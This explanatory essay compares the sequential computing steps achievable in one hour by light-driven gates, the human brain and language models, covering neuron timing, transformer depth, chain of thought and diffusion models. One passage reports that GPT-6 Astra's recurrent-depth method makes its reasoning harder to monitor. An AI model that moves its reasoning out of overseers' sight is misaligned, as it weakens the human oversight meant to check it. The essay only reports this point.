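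Heide, Keathley and Kling (2024) write in *Petahertz electronics* that conventional electronics, which works by switching voltages on and off, cannot be scaled beyond gigahertz frequencies. This is a fair description of whole processors but not of every transistor. In 2015 engineers demonstrated a transistor circuit that amplified signals at one terahertz (10¹² cycles per second). Processors run slower because, unlike an amplifier, they have to pass each signal through many transistors and wires in one cycle.

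### Superconducting logic

Some circuits avoid the voltage problem by using superconductors, metals that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Their switches, called Josephson junctions, represent a bit by the presence or absence of a tiny voltage pulse about two picoseconds long. In 1999 one such circuit counted pulses at 770 gigahertz by flipping a single bit each time a pulse arrived. At that rate it would flip 2.8 × 10¹⁵ times in an hour. Each flip depends on the one before, but only trivially, because the final value depends only on whether the number of pulses is odd or even.

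Larger superconducting circuits are slower. In 2020 a Japanese team demonstrated a simple 4-bit processor running at 32 gigahertz, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴ cycles an hour. Cooling such circuits to four degrees above absolute zero requires a refrigerator that uses hundreds of watts for each watt of heat it removes and would not fit inside the reference device.

This technology probably cannot switch in anything close to a femtosecond, because the energies involved are too small. In niobium, the usual material, breaking up the electron pairs that carry current without resistance takes about three thousandths of an electronvolt. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, a change that uses this much energy takes at least a third of a picosecond, hundreds of times the minimum for a change that uses one electronvolt.

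### Petahertz experiments

Physicists can switch a current in femtoseconds by using light instead of a voltage pulse, because light's electric field reverses direction hundreds of trillions of times a second. Physics World's *Logic gate breaks speed record* covers a 2022 experiment by a group from Rochester and Erlangen. Two laser pulses each produced a burst of current in a device made with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and the gate's output depended on whether the bursts added up or cancelled. The group put the gate's upper speed limit at 0.36 petahertz, or one operation per 2.8 femtoseconds.

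The best-known result since then is *Light-induced quantum tunnelling current in graphene* by Sennary, Shah and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025), who switched a current off in 630 attoseconds. They put silicon between two pieces of graphene and hit the device with two laser pulses, each lasting 6.5 femtoseconds. They then measured the current at different delays between the pulses. It fell from 29 billionths of an ampere to less than one billionth as the delay changed by 630 attoseconds.

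The switching time measures how quickly the current follows the light. The laser's light has a wavelength of about 750 nanometres, so a quarter of one oscillation lasts 625 attoseconds, almost exactly the switching time. TechSpot wrote that the laser itself switched on and off at a rate of 638 attoseconds, but it fired only 20,000 times a second, so the device receives 72 million pairs of pulses in an hour. A single processor core goes through that many cycles in about a hundredth of a second. The current meter was slower still, with a response time of milliseconds. The paper's logic gates combined the laser-driven current with a steady one, and they too worked no faster than the laser fired.

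Work in 2026 has improved control over such currents, though not always at petahertz speeds. *Coherent Control of High-Order Lightwave Currents in Gate-Tunable Bilayer Graphene* (2026) shows that ordinary voltages can change how a light-driven current in two layers of graphene responds to stronger light. The current reversed direction as the light grew stronger at one voltage setting but not at another. A designer would need adjustments like this to make many light-driven elements behave alike. Ynet's *Israeli-linked breakthrough pushes light control to record speeds* (2026) reports a patterned film that manipulates light in 74 femtoseconds. A machine that could chain such operations without a pause would complete about 5 × 10¹⁶ in an hour.

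Optical switches still use a lot of energy. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania built a system in which light switches light using about 4 femtojoules, 1.4 million times Landauer's minimum. The Brighter Side of News' *UPenn physicists make ‘light’ work of computing* reports this as a new benchmark for this type of device. One such switch operating every femtosecond, if it could go that fast, would use four watts.

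Sequential computing also requires each gate's output to drive the next gate. In the experiments at Rochester and Erlangen and by Sennary and colleagues, the output was a small current that was read by ordinary instruments and did not drive a second light-driven gate. The 2022 group expected connecting many gates without losing speed to be much harder than making one fast gate. Bechhofer and colleagues write that multi-step logic, memory and data transfer at petahertz speeds will require electrically connected gates that influence one another, and that engineers have lacked simulations that can handle large networks of them. Their model cuts the time to simulate one structure from hours to seconds, and they have proposed an experiment to test how well it predicts the effect of one element's current on another.

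## The human brain over one hour

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, take about a trillion times as long to respond as light-driven gates, which switch in about a femtosecond. But neurons can drive one another, and nobody has yet made one light-driven gate drive the next. A neuron receives pulses from other neurons at junctions called synapses. The pulses open channels in its membrane, and charged atoms flow through, changing the voltage across it. If enough pulses arrive close together, the voltage crosses a threshold and the neuron fires a pulse of its own. This takes roughly 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a chain of neurons in which each waits for the one before can take between 360,000 and 3.6 million steps in an hour, which is as many cycles as a processor core completes in under a millisecond.

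Physics would allow much faster steps at the brain's temperature. *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) applies the Margolus–Levitin formula to the typical thermal energy at 37 °C and gets a minimum of 39 femtoseconds per step. Neurons are slow for chemical reasons. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2007) relates the pace of thought to the speed of signals along nerve fibres and the time that receptor molecules take to change state. Even the body's fastest fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second, so a signal needs more than a millisecond to cross the brain. In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) simulated fast and slow receptors with time constants of 2 and 100 milliseconds. A chain that relied on the slow receptors at every step would complete only about 36,000 steps in the hour.

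The brain makes up for this by working in parallel. It has about 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives estimates of its total work ranging from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, depending on which neural events count as operations. At the middle figure, 10¹⁶, the brain performs 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in an hour, or ten trillion in parallel every millisecond. A serial processor would need to take a step every tenth of a femtosecond to match that, ten times faster than Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter.

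### The 100-step argument

People can recognise something and respond to it in about half a second. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded that if a neuron takes about 5 milliseconds per step, the brain can use only about 100 sequential steps to do this. The artificial intelligence programs of the day needed millions of steps for much simpler tasks. In *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), Feldman called the small number of sequential steps the most obvious constraint that biology puts on theories of cognition.

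A hundred steps can achieve a lot if each one combines many inputs. Dividing the brain's synapses by its neurons gives an average of about 1,000 to 12,000 inputs per neuron. With that many inputs, one neuron's output could in principle depend on every other neuron in the brain after three or four steps. A tree of two-input gates would need 37 layers to combine as many signals.

The number of neurons also limits a method's width. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* points out that each retina signals the brain through more than a million cells. A method that set aside one neuron for every possible line between two points on the retina would need about 10¹² neurons, roughly ten times as many as the brain has. The neuron count therefore rules out many of the shallow methods that might replace the very deep ones that Feldman and Ballard's argument excludes.

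*Speed of processing in the human visual system* (Thorpe, Fize and Marlot, 1996) later reported the best-known measurement of how quickly people recognise things. Participants saw photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and had to respond only if the picture contained an animal. They were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. That time includes moving the hand, so the team also recorded electrical signals from the scalp. About 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, signals over the front of the brain began to differ between pictures with and without animals, which means the brain had already distinguished the two kinds by then.

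If each step takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, 150 milliseconds allows 15 to 150 steps, some of which take place in the retina. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the signal must pass through the visual areas essentially once, from the eye forwards, with little time for loops. In a later experiment, people moved their eyes towards an animal as early as 120 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Simple differences between the two sets of pictures, such as brightness, could not explain responses that fast, so they are less likely to explain the early signal either.

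Practice does not seem to shorten visual processing. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they sorted new scenes just as fast as the familiar ones (*A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, 2001). The researchers inferred that vision has a number of stages that training cannot compress.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that the 100-step argument refutes only the idea that the brain works like an ordinary computer, with one instruction per neural step. A mind that manipulates symbols by rules could still work within 100 steps if it applied many rules at once. Their objection seems right, and the argument also doesn't cover what the brain can do in more than half a second. An hour holds 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds. Recognition takes few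 steps partly because evolution and years of seeing have prepared the brain for it, much as a lookup table stores results computed earlier.

### Thinking one step at a time

A person reasoning deliberately completes far fewer than 720,000 steps in an hour. Zylberberg and colleagues estimate that each operation takes 100 to 500 milliseconds when a person strings several together in a new order. At that pace, a person can complete 7,200 to 36,000 mental steps in an hour, each of which takes from ten to several hundred neural steps.

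In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009), Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene asked people to add two to a digit, or subtract two from it, and then say whether the result was larger or smaller than five. The comparison needs the result of the arithmetic, but people began comparing before the arithmetic had finished, and at first they used the digit on the screen. If the task is to add two to 4, the correct answer is "larger", because the result is 6, but the early comparison points to "smaller". The overlap therefore saves little time, because the early comparison uses the wrong input.

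When the same experiments used digits that people did not consciously see, each operation could still proceed by itself, but the chain of two could not. Sackur and Dehaene concluded that chaining is slow, effortful and dependent on conscious control. *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* (Fan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) compared two quick tasks that depended on each other with two that didn't. The dependent pair took longer, even after allowing for the usual delay from doing two things in a row, and its timing was more variable.

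A single mental step, even one as simple as adding 5 and 3, can consist of smaller steps done in order. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017) asked adults to point to the answers of one-digit sums on a number line and tracked their fingers. The finger first headed for the larger number, then veered towards the answer by an amount proportional to the smaller number.

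People also struggle to do two unrelated tasks at once. Suppose someone has to press one key with the left hand when they hear a tone and another with the right hand when they see a letter. If the letter appears soon after the tone, the second response is delayed, even though the tasks use different senses and different hands. Psychologists call this delay the *psychological refractory period*. The usual explanation is that perceiving and moving for the two tasks can overlap, but the brain can choose only one response at a time.

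Zylberberg and colleagues built a network of simulated neurons that behaves this way. Its sensory cells respond to the second stimulus as quickly as usual and hold the result. The cells that connect stimuli to responses cannot use that result yet, because the groups of neurons that set up each task suppress one another. When the first response is over, the suppression ends and the second task proceeds. The network closely reproduces human response times, but it can perform only a few tasks. The team expects a bottleneck because people can take on a huge range of tasks, but they did not investigate how a limited number of neurons could store that range.

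*The human Turing machine* (Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues, 2011) proposes that conscious reasoning works as a slow serial program in which each step is a massively parallel competition. Many possible next moves gather support at the same time, the first to reach a threshold wins, and its result goes into memory, where it influences the next competition. The paper describes strict seriality as only a first approximation, because losing candidates can stay partly active.

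### Ten bits per second

Another way to measure the speed of thought is by the information in a person's behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, start with an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer, so the typist handles about 10 bits per second. Typing random letters doesn't raise the rate much, because typists slow down sharply.

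The typist's fingers might limit the rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats of perception and memory. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder took in the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards, 226 bits, in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

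At 10 bits per second, an hour of behaviour conveys 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the six million colour-sensing cells in one eye can transmit far more, 1.6 billion bits per second. They call the hundred-million-fold gap between sensing and behaviour perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

Their figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Their table lists 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, though they think the speech figure is too high because it includes some of the redundancy of language. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (Wiederhold, 2025) reports rates of up to 42 bits per second in short memory events. The rate falls steadily as the memorising time grows, so a rate from a twelve-second event would overstate what anyone could do for an hour.

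Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised a more basic objection in reply, that the low rate may describe deliberate thinking but leaves out the control of movement, which is largely unconscious. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they hold that moving the body occupies the majority of neurons in the brain and spinal cord and accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would raise the rate vastly, but he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks. Zheng and Meister count only differences that matter to a chosen task, a rule that suits typing better than keeping one's balance. In typing, hitting a different key counts and hitting the same key harder does not, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains.

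None of this converts into a number of sequential steps, and it's a coincidence that 36,000 is also the largest number of mental steps in the earlier estimate. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and picks one of 30 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, no matter how many steps of reasoning led to the choice.

### Record mental calculation

Mental arithmetic is a better check because its operations are easy to count. World Mental Calculation's *Fastest Possible Processing Speed of the Human Brain* breaks several record performances from 2018 and 2019 into elementary operations. One of its readers added the example of a Japanese class summing fifteen three-digit numbers shown in 1.85 seconds. The site's author estimates that 13 of the additions had to happen in that time.

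| Feat | Operations | Time | Time per operation | Operations in an hour at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add ten 10-digit numbers | 100 one-digit additions | 10 s | 100 ms | 36,000 |
| Multiply two 8-digit numbers | 64 products, 63 additions | 16.2 s | 128 ms | 28,000 |
| Add flashed 3-digit numbers | 13 additions | 1.85 s | 142 ms | 25,000 |
| Find the weekday of a date | 3 recalled codes, 2 additions | 0.43 s | 86 ms | 42,000 |

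These paces cluster around the fast end of the 100 to 500 milliseconds per chained step measured in laboratory studies. The agreement is only rough, because the rate depends on what counts as one operation. Adding a product to a running total takes two or three one-digit operations, and counting them separately would double the multiplication's rate. Some operations can also overlap. The 64 products don't depend on one another, so a person could recall the next one while adding the last. The flashed numbers come closest to a sequential chain, because each new number is added to a running total. Nobody keeps up such a pace for an hour, so about 36,000 steps, or one every 100 milliseconds, is a generous limit for deliberate calculation.

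World Mental Calculation converts the same records into 61 to 80 bits per second. Its figures are higher than Zheng and Meister's because it counts the choices made during the calculation, while they count only the output. The sum of ten 10-digit numbers contains only about 35 bits, so by Zheng and Meister's measure the champion produced 3.5 bits per second in a calculation that the website rates at 73.

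The weekday record also shows how experts get round the limit by memorising tables. *Table-Based Encodings for Conway's Doomsday Algorithm* (2026) compares a standard method of finding weekdays with a table-based one. The standard method has five operations that depend on one another and involve numbers up to 124. The table-based method needs four operations, uses no number above 6, and has independent month and year steps. Five sequential steps at 100 milliseconds each would take 0.5 seconds, longer than the 0.43 seconds the record holder needed per date. One competitor reports saving another addition by memorising 500 codes, one for each year in the competition's range. A brain with some 10¹⁴ synapses has plenty of room for such small tables.

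### Is the slow, wide design a handicap?

The brain is poorly suited to long chains of dependent steps, but it uses only about 20 watts. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. Slow neurons help keep energy use low. A neuron's membrane responds faster if it lets more charged atoms leak through, but the cell then spends more energy pumping them back. A brain with fewer, faster neurons would use more energy for the same total work, much as a chip does at a higher clock speed.

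Some researchers say that evolution has brought the brain's energy use almost to the physical minimum. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* uses a model to estimate the Landauer limit for the brain's activity at 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so the paper rates it 79% efficient. The estimate depends on treating each new stretch of a neuron's voltage as the erasure of the old one. Dividing 2.37 watts by Landauer's minimum energy per erased bit gives about nine billion erased bits per neuron per second, whereas Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits per second. *Brain activity and cognition* reports measurements in blowflies that found an energy use of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit of visual information, some 17 million times the minimum. The brain may well be efficient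 for something made of cells, but the claim that it is close to a physical limit is not convincing.

Adding neurons gives a brain more parallel capacity, but it also tends to lengthen the wires, which makes each step take longer. *Evolution of the human brain* argues that wiring and signal-processing time limit what any brain can do. About 95% of the energy that neurons use goes to communication, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, and the human brain contains more than 100,000 kilometres of connections.

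Critics of the design mostly object that so much parallel hardware produces a single train of thought. *The evolution of human-type consciousness* describes conscious control as slow, prone to error, limited to one channel, and inferior in many respects to the older, unconscious parallel system. Zheng and Meister make the same criticism using neuron counts. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can make simple decisions much as monkeys do, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. A chess player who could examine many lines of play at once would have a powerful advantage, yet even grandmasters examine them one at a time.

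Zheng and Meister suspect that people think one thought at a time because of how nervous systems evolved. The first nervous systems steered animals towards food, and an animal can be in only one place and move in only one direction at a time. If abstract thought reuses that machinery, it may have inherited the restriction. Saving energy doesn't explain the restriction, because the neurons use power anyway. Zheng and Meister add that 10 bits per second was enough for survival in a world that changes slowly, and they expect that machines will one day make some environments too fast for people.

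In Zylberberg and colleagues' account, the bottleneck results from the brain's ability to connect any stimulus to any response. Zheng and Meister offer a similar idea, which they call very speculative, that the billions of neurons behind slow thought may switch the brain between tasks. Making tea, for example, takes 45 brief subtasks, each with its own flow of information from the senses to the muscles. In most laboratory experiments, an animal faces one simple choice over and over, so these experiments could not detect such switching machinery even if it fills the prefrontal cortex.

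## Language models over one hour

Language models run on chips whose clocks tick about a billion times a second, but they produce text far more slowly. A model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose a token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, often around a hundred. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large tables of weights fixed in training. Each layer also needs the output of the one below, so the layers run one after another. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs the whole stack again to choose the next one.

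### Fifty tokens a second

Erdil (2024) argued in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a chip's clock speed does not measure how fast an AI system thinks. Some people compare clock speed with the rate at which neurons fire, 1 to 100 times a second, and conclude that AI systems think many orders of magnitude faster than people. Erdil's example was Nvidia's A100 chip, whose clock runs at 1.41 gigahertz. A read from the nearest memory takes about 30 clock cycles, and one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With the overhead of starting a job, even the smallest matrix multiplication (the operation that applies a table of weights) takes about 4.5 microseconds. One large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds, or 141,000 cycles.

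Erdil assumed 100 layers, each with two multiplications that have to run in sequence:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token

At 20 milliseconds per token, the model would write 50 tokens a second. In an hour, it would write 180,000 tokens and complete 36 million dependent multiplications. The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, which increases the total work but doesn't lengthen any one user's chain of dependent steps.

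The 100 microseconds per multiplication is due more to cost than to physical limits. Each multiplication could take closer to 4.5 microseconds if an operator split it among many chips and left most of their capacity unused. Two hundred multiplications would then take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second, ignoring communication between the chips.

Erdil also compared total work. He estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. One pass through a large model of the time took 10¹¹ to 10¹², so the brain's total was enough for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models didn't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. But a brain couldn't run such a model that fast, because each of its steps takes at least a millisecond. A chain of 200 steps for each token would take at least 0.2 seconds, limiting the brain to five tokens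 a second.

### Token speeds in 2026

Erdil's figure is out of date for the fastest hardware but still fits ordinary services. In May 2026 the chipmaker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second. According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), this was 23 times the speed of the median GPU-based cloud service, which implies a median of about 43 tokens a second.

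The fastest machines save time by storing the weights close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs), such as the A100, fetch them from separate memory chips. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory on it, according to *Hardwired*. The Toronto startup Taalas etches the weights of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently into its chip. Taalas reports a speed of 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, and Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* lists measured results from 14,357 to 16,960.

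Large commercial models have sped up too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Fable 5, which puts Fable 5 at about 70 (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). On his AI blog, Willison quotes an OpenAI engineer's figure of over 1,200 tokens a second for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 3,431 for Google's Gemma 4 31B on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips, and 10,996 in Nvidia's own demonstration.

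| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Time per token | Tokens in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's 2024 estimate | 50 | 20 ms | 180,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | 750 | 1.3 ms | 2.7 million |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 1.0 ms | 3.5 million |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 0.83 ms | 4.3 million |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 0.29 ms | 12 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | 0.06 ms | 61 million |

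The Groq test ran one request at a time, which is the right condition for measuring the longest chain of sequential steps. The services Groq outpaced were handling many customers at once, so Tom's Hardware is right to call the comparison uneven.

At Erdil's 200 dependent multiplications per token, a speed of 981 tokens a second amounts to 706 million an hour, about 20 times his figure. The Taalas chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. At two multiplications per layer, the chip completes 3.9 billion an hour, or one every 0.9 microseconds.

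Token speeds can overstate the number of passes. Some services have a small model predict several tokens ahead, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. One pass can therefore produce several tokens when they are easy to predict.

A matrix multiplication is itself many steps deep. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the longest chain of single operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in one pass through a model. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest and 11,662 in the largest, though a more efficient circuit might compute the same function in fewer. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations in the largest model, because a model can add up contributions from many tokens in pairs.

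Llama 3.1 8B has about as many layers as Gemma 3 4B, whose bound is 6,206 operations. At 17,000 tokens a second, the Taalas chip would therefore complete at most about 4 × 10¹¹ dependent operations in an hour. A 6-gigahertz processor core runs more than 50 times as many cycles in that time.

### One pass has constant depth

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, in which each layer processes every token of the input at the same time. In one pass, a transformer of fixed size can solve only problems in *TC⁰*, the class of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays the same however long the input is. These circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

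Most of the work in a layer concerns one token at a time and doesn't grow deeper with the text. The exception is attention, in which each token takes a weighted sum over the tokens before it. Majority gates can add up any number of fixed-precision numbers in a constant number of layers, so each transformer layer becomes a fixed number of circuit layers. A model with a fixed number of layers therefore has constant depth. (The count by Brown-Cohen and colleagues grows slightly with the text only because their gates take at most two inputs.)

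For example, suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and a model has to work out their final order from the list of shuffles. Any two successive shuffles combine into one, so a parallel machine can combine them in pairs and finish a million shuffles in 20 rounds. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of rounds can't be much smaller, because researchers widely suspect that constant-depth circuits can't solve this problem without an enormous number of gates. If so, any fixed transformer fails in a single pass once the list is long enough.

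A recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates an internal state, needs only a table of the 14,400 ways to combine two orders. But it must process tokens in sequence, so with 96 layers it takes 96 dependent steps for every token of input, while a 96-layer transformer takes 96 for the whole input. Transformers replaced recurrent networks partly because having fewer dependent steps made them much faster to train on parallel chips.

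The theorem is about a fixed model given ever-longer inputs, so it doesn't show that a model with a hundred layers will fail on a list of ten shuffles. Liu and colleagues call transformers "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems, but the existence of such problems would require P to be larger than NC.

### Written tokens add depth

In a transformer, information flows up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but a late layer can send its result to an early one only through the text. The token that the last layer produces becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. A model that writes out its reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, can therefore run a chain of sequential steps as long as the text it writes.

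Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 96-layer model and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training, the text already exists, so the model processes all the tokens at once in 96 steps. Generating the same text takes 3,145,728 steps.

For the cups, the model can write down the order after every shuffle, so each pass has to apply only one shuffle. At ten tokens per shuffle, a model running at 981 tokens a second could follow about 350,000 shuffles in an hour, roughly ten times a generous estimate of how many deliberate mental steps a person can take in that time. A transformer can solve any problem in P if the number of tokens it writes may grow as a fixed power of the input length. Many tokens in ordinary reasoning don't advance the computation, because they are there for grammar or repeat earlier results.

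A model can also gain depth by running the same layers several times before it produces a token. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses such a method, called recurrent depth. OpenAI admits that this makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. A week after the release, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still described accounts of the architecture as rumours.

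The added depth is probably modest. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's most advanced models are at most about twice as deep as GPT-4. It also describes a looped model with 3.5 billion weights that matched conventional models with 50 billion. With a fixed number of loops, each pass is still in TC⁰. But if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input length, one pass is deep enough for problems like the cups.

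### Does longer reasoning help?

Several experiments have compared one long chain of thought with many short ones totaling the same number of tokens. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025) made this comparison on four sets of math problems, from school competitions to olympiads. According to Liu and colleagues, one long chain consistently scored higher than a majority vote among shorter ones.

Also in 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. On a test of graduate-level science, longer reasoning kept improving accuracy until it reached the limit on how much text the model could take in, while majority voting among several answers levelled off.

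These results fit the theory but don't show that the problems need long chains. A longer chain also gives the model time to check its work and try another approach, which would help on a problem of any depth. Majority voting is also a weak use of parallel computing, because the separate attempts never share partial results. A cleaner test would use problems of known depth, such as the cups, and vary depth and width separately. Liu and colleagues call for benchmarks that do this.

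Kevin Wang and colleagues (2025) varied depth and width separately in networks trained to control simulated robots. On a humanoid body, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096 units.

### Diffusion models

Some generative models, called *diffusion models*, start with random noise in place of the answer and clean it up over many rounds, instead of writing one token after another. Each round uses the same network and needs the result of the one before. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this process is still less sequential than a chain of thought. If the network's depth is constant, any problem the model solves reliably is in TC⁰, however many rounds it runs.

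The proof uses a 2024 result by Gen Li and Yuling Yan on how quickly diffusion converges. After T rounds, the distribution of the model's outputs differs from the correct one by at most

c × (d (log T)³ / T + ε √(log T))

Here c is a constant, d is roughly the number of independent ways the answers can vary, and ε is the network's average error in estimating how to remove the noise. If d stays fixed as the problems get larger and ε is small enough, some fixed number of rounds gives the right answer more than half the time on problems of every size. Because each round runs a constant-depth network, the whole computation then has constant depth too.

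The model is still random, so the proof uses a majority vote over many copies run side by side. With enough copies, some choice of random numbers gives the right answer for every input of a given length, and those numbers can be built into a circuit. Finding them might take exponential time, so the theorem shows only that a shallow circuit exists.

Extra rounds could still help a particular model. The theorem implies that no constant-depth network can learn to remove noise accurately on an inherently serial problem, because otherwise the problem could be solved in parallel.

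The theorem doesn't cover a network whose depth grows with the input, or one that estimates the noise badly. A network trained for some other purpose could in principle carry out any computation over repeated rounds. The assumption of a fixed d suits a one-word answer much better than a long text, which can vary in more ways as it grows, so the theorem may not cover a diffusion model that writes out pages of reasoning.

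In practice, diffusion models gain little from many rounds. Liu and colleagues cite a language model that did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024, and a model that judged distances in photographs about as well with 5 rounds as with 100. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a language model that cleans up a whole block of tokens together. The model can use up to 48 rounds per block but usually stops after 12 to 16.

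One round of DiffusionGemma is at most 23,571 operations deep, compared with 21,235 for one token from a similar conventional model. Over all its rounds, a typical block takes at most about 280,000 to 380,000 dependent operations. The conventional model could run a chain of up to 2.1 million dependent operations while writing just 100 tokens. A diffusion model can write quickly without running a long chain, so its token speed is a poor measure of how many sequential steps it computes.

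### Running a program

A language model that can run programs doesn't have to write out every step of a chain. Time-lock puzzles, for example, use repeated squaring. With 2,048-bit numbers, each result has 617 decimal digits, or about 206 tokens at three digits per token. Even if a model needed no written working, writing down the results would limit the Taalas chip to about 300,000 squarings in an hour. The same model could write a short program in a fraction of a second, and a laptop could then run 3 billion squarings in the hour.

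A commenter on Erdil's post pointed out that the machine's speed advantage over people varies widely by task. At 50 tokens a second, a model wrote about 20 times faster than a person typing, but computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. A model that writes and runs code can also use the computer's faster arithmetic.

The program only helps with steps that the model can specify in advance. If each step requires judgement, such as reading an error message and deciding what to change, the model has to be run again for each one. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes this as a loop in which the result of each code run determines the agent's next step. The Ultrafast version of Astra generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard version, but this shortens only the model's part of the loop.

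If a model writes 300 tokens per round of the loop at 750 tokens a second, and each program runs for 0.1 seconds, a round takes half a second and an hour fits 7,200 rounds. Each program can run half a billion dependent steps, but the model can change its approach only 7,200 times. Real tasks can be much slower. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra averaged about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, according to TechRadar.

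### What fits in 1.4 kilograms

Most of the speeds in the table come from equipment far larger than the reference device. Tom's Hardware estimates that Gemma 4 31B needs about 62 of the Groq chips just to hold its weights, and that a large model needs more than a thousand, spread over several racks.

The Taalas HC1, a single 815-square-millimetre chip on a plug-in card that uses about 200 watts, comes closest to fitting. Such cards typically weigh about a kilogram and take up about a litre, so one would probably fit if power and cooling air came from outside, as blood does for the brain. The card would generate 61 million tokens in an hour, but with a small 2024 model far less capable than the best models of 2026. The device could also run programs on an ordinary processor chip, which would add only a few grams.

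Packaging and cooling take up most of a card's weight. The HC1 chip itself weighs about 1.5 grams at the usual wafer thickness. A trillion weights at the same density would need 125 chips, or about 190 grams of silicon. Running all of them at once would take 25 kilowatts, far too much heat for 1.3 litres of hardware to get rid of easily. But a single chain uses only a few layers at a time, so most of the chips could be idle. Nobody has built such a device. Financial Express reports that Taalas planned a second generation for the largest models by the winter of 2026, using several chips.

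Another commenter on Erdil's post, an AI chip engineer, estimated in 2024 that a network with dedicated circuits for every connection could run about a million times faster than the brain. The engineer assumed that the brain computes about one layer per millisecond. The HC1 computes about 540 layers per millisecond, so hard-wiring a model has so far made it hundreds of times faster than that assumed rate, rather than a million times. Erdil replied that circuits for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometres if laid out flat, and that light could cross them only about 300,000 times a second.

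## Block's one-hour conversation machine: storing answers instead of computing them

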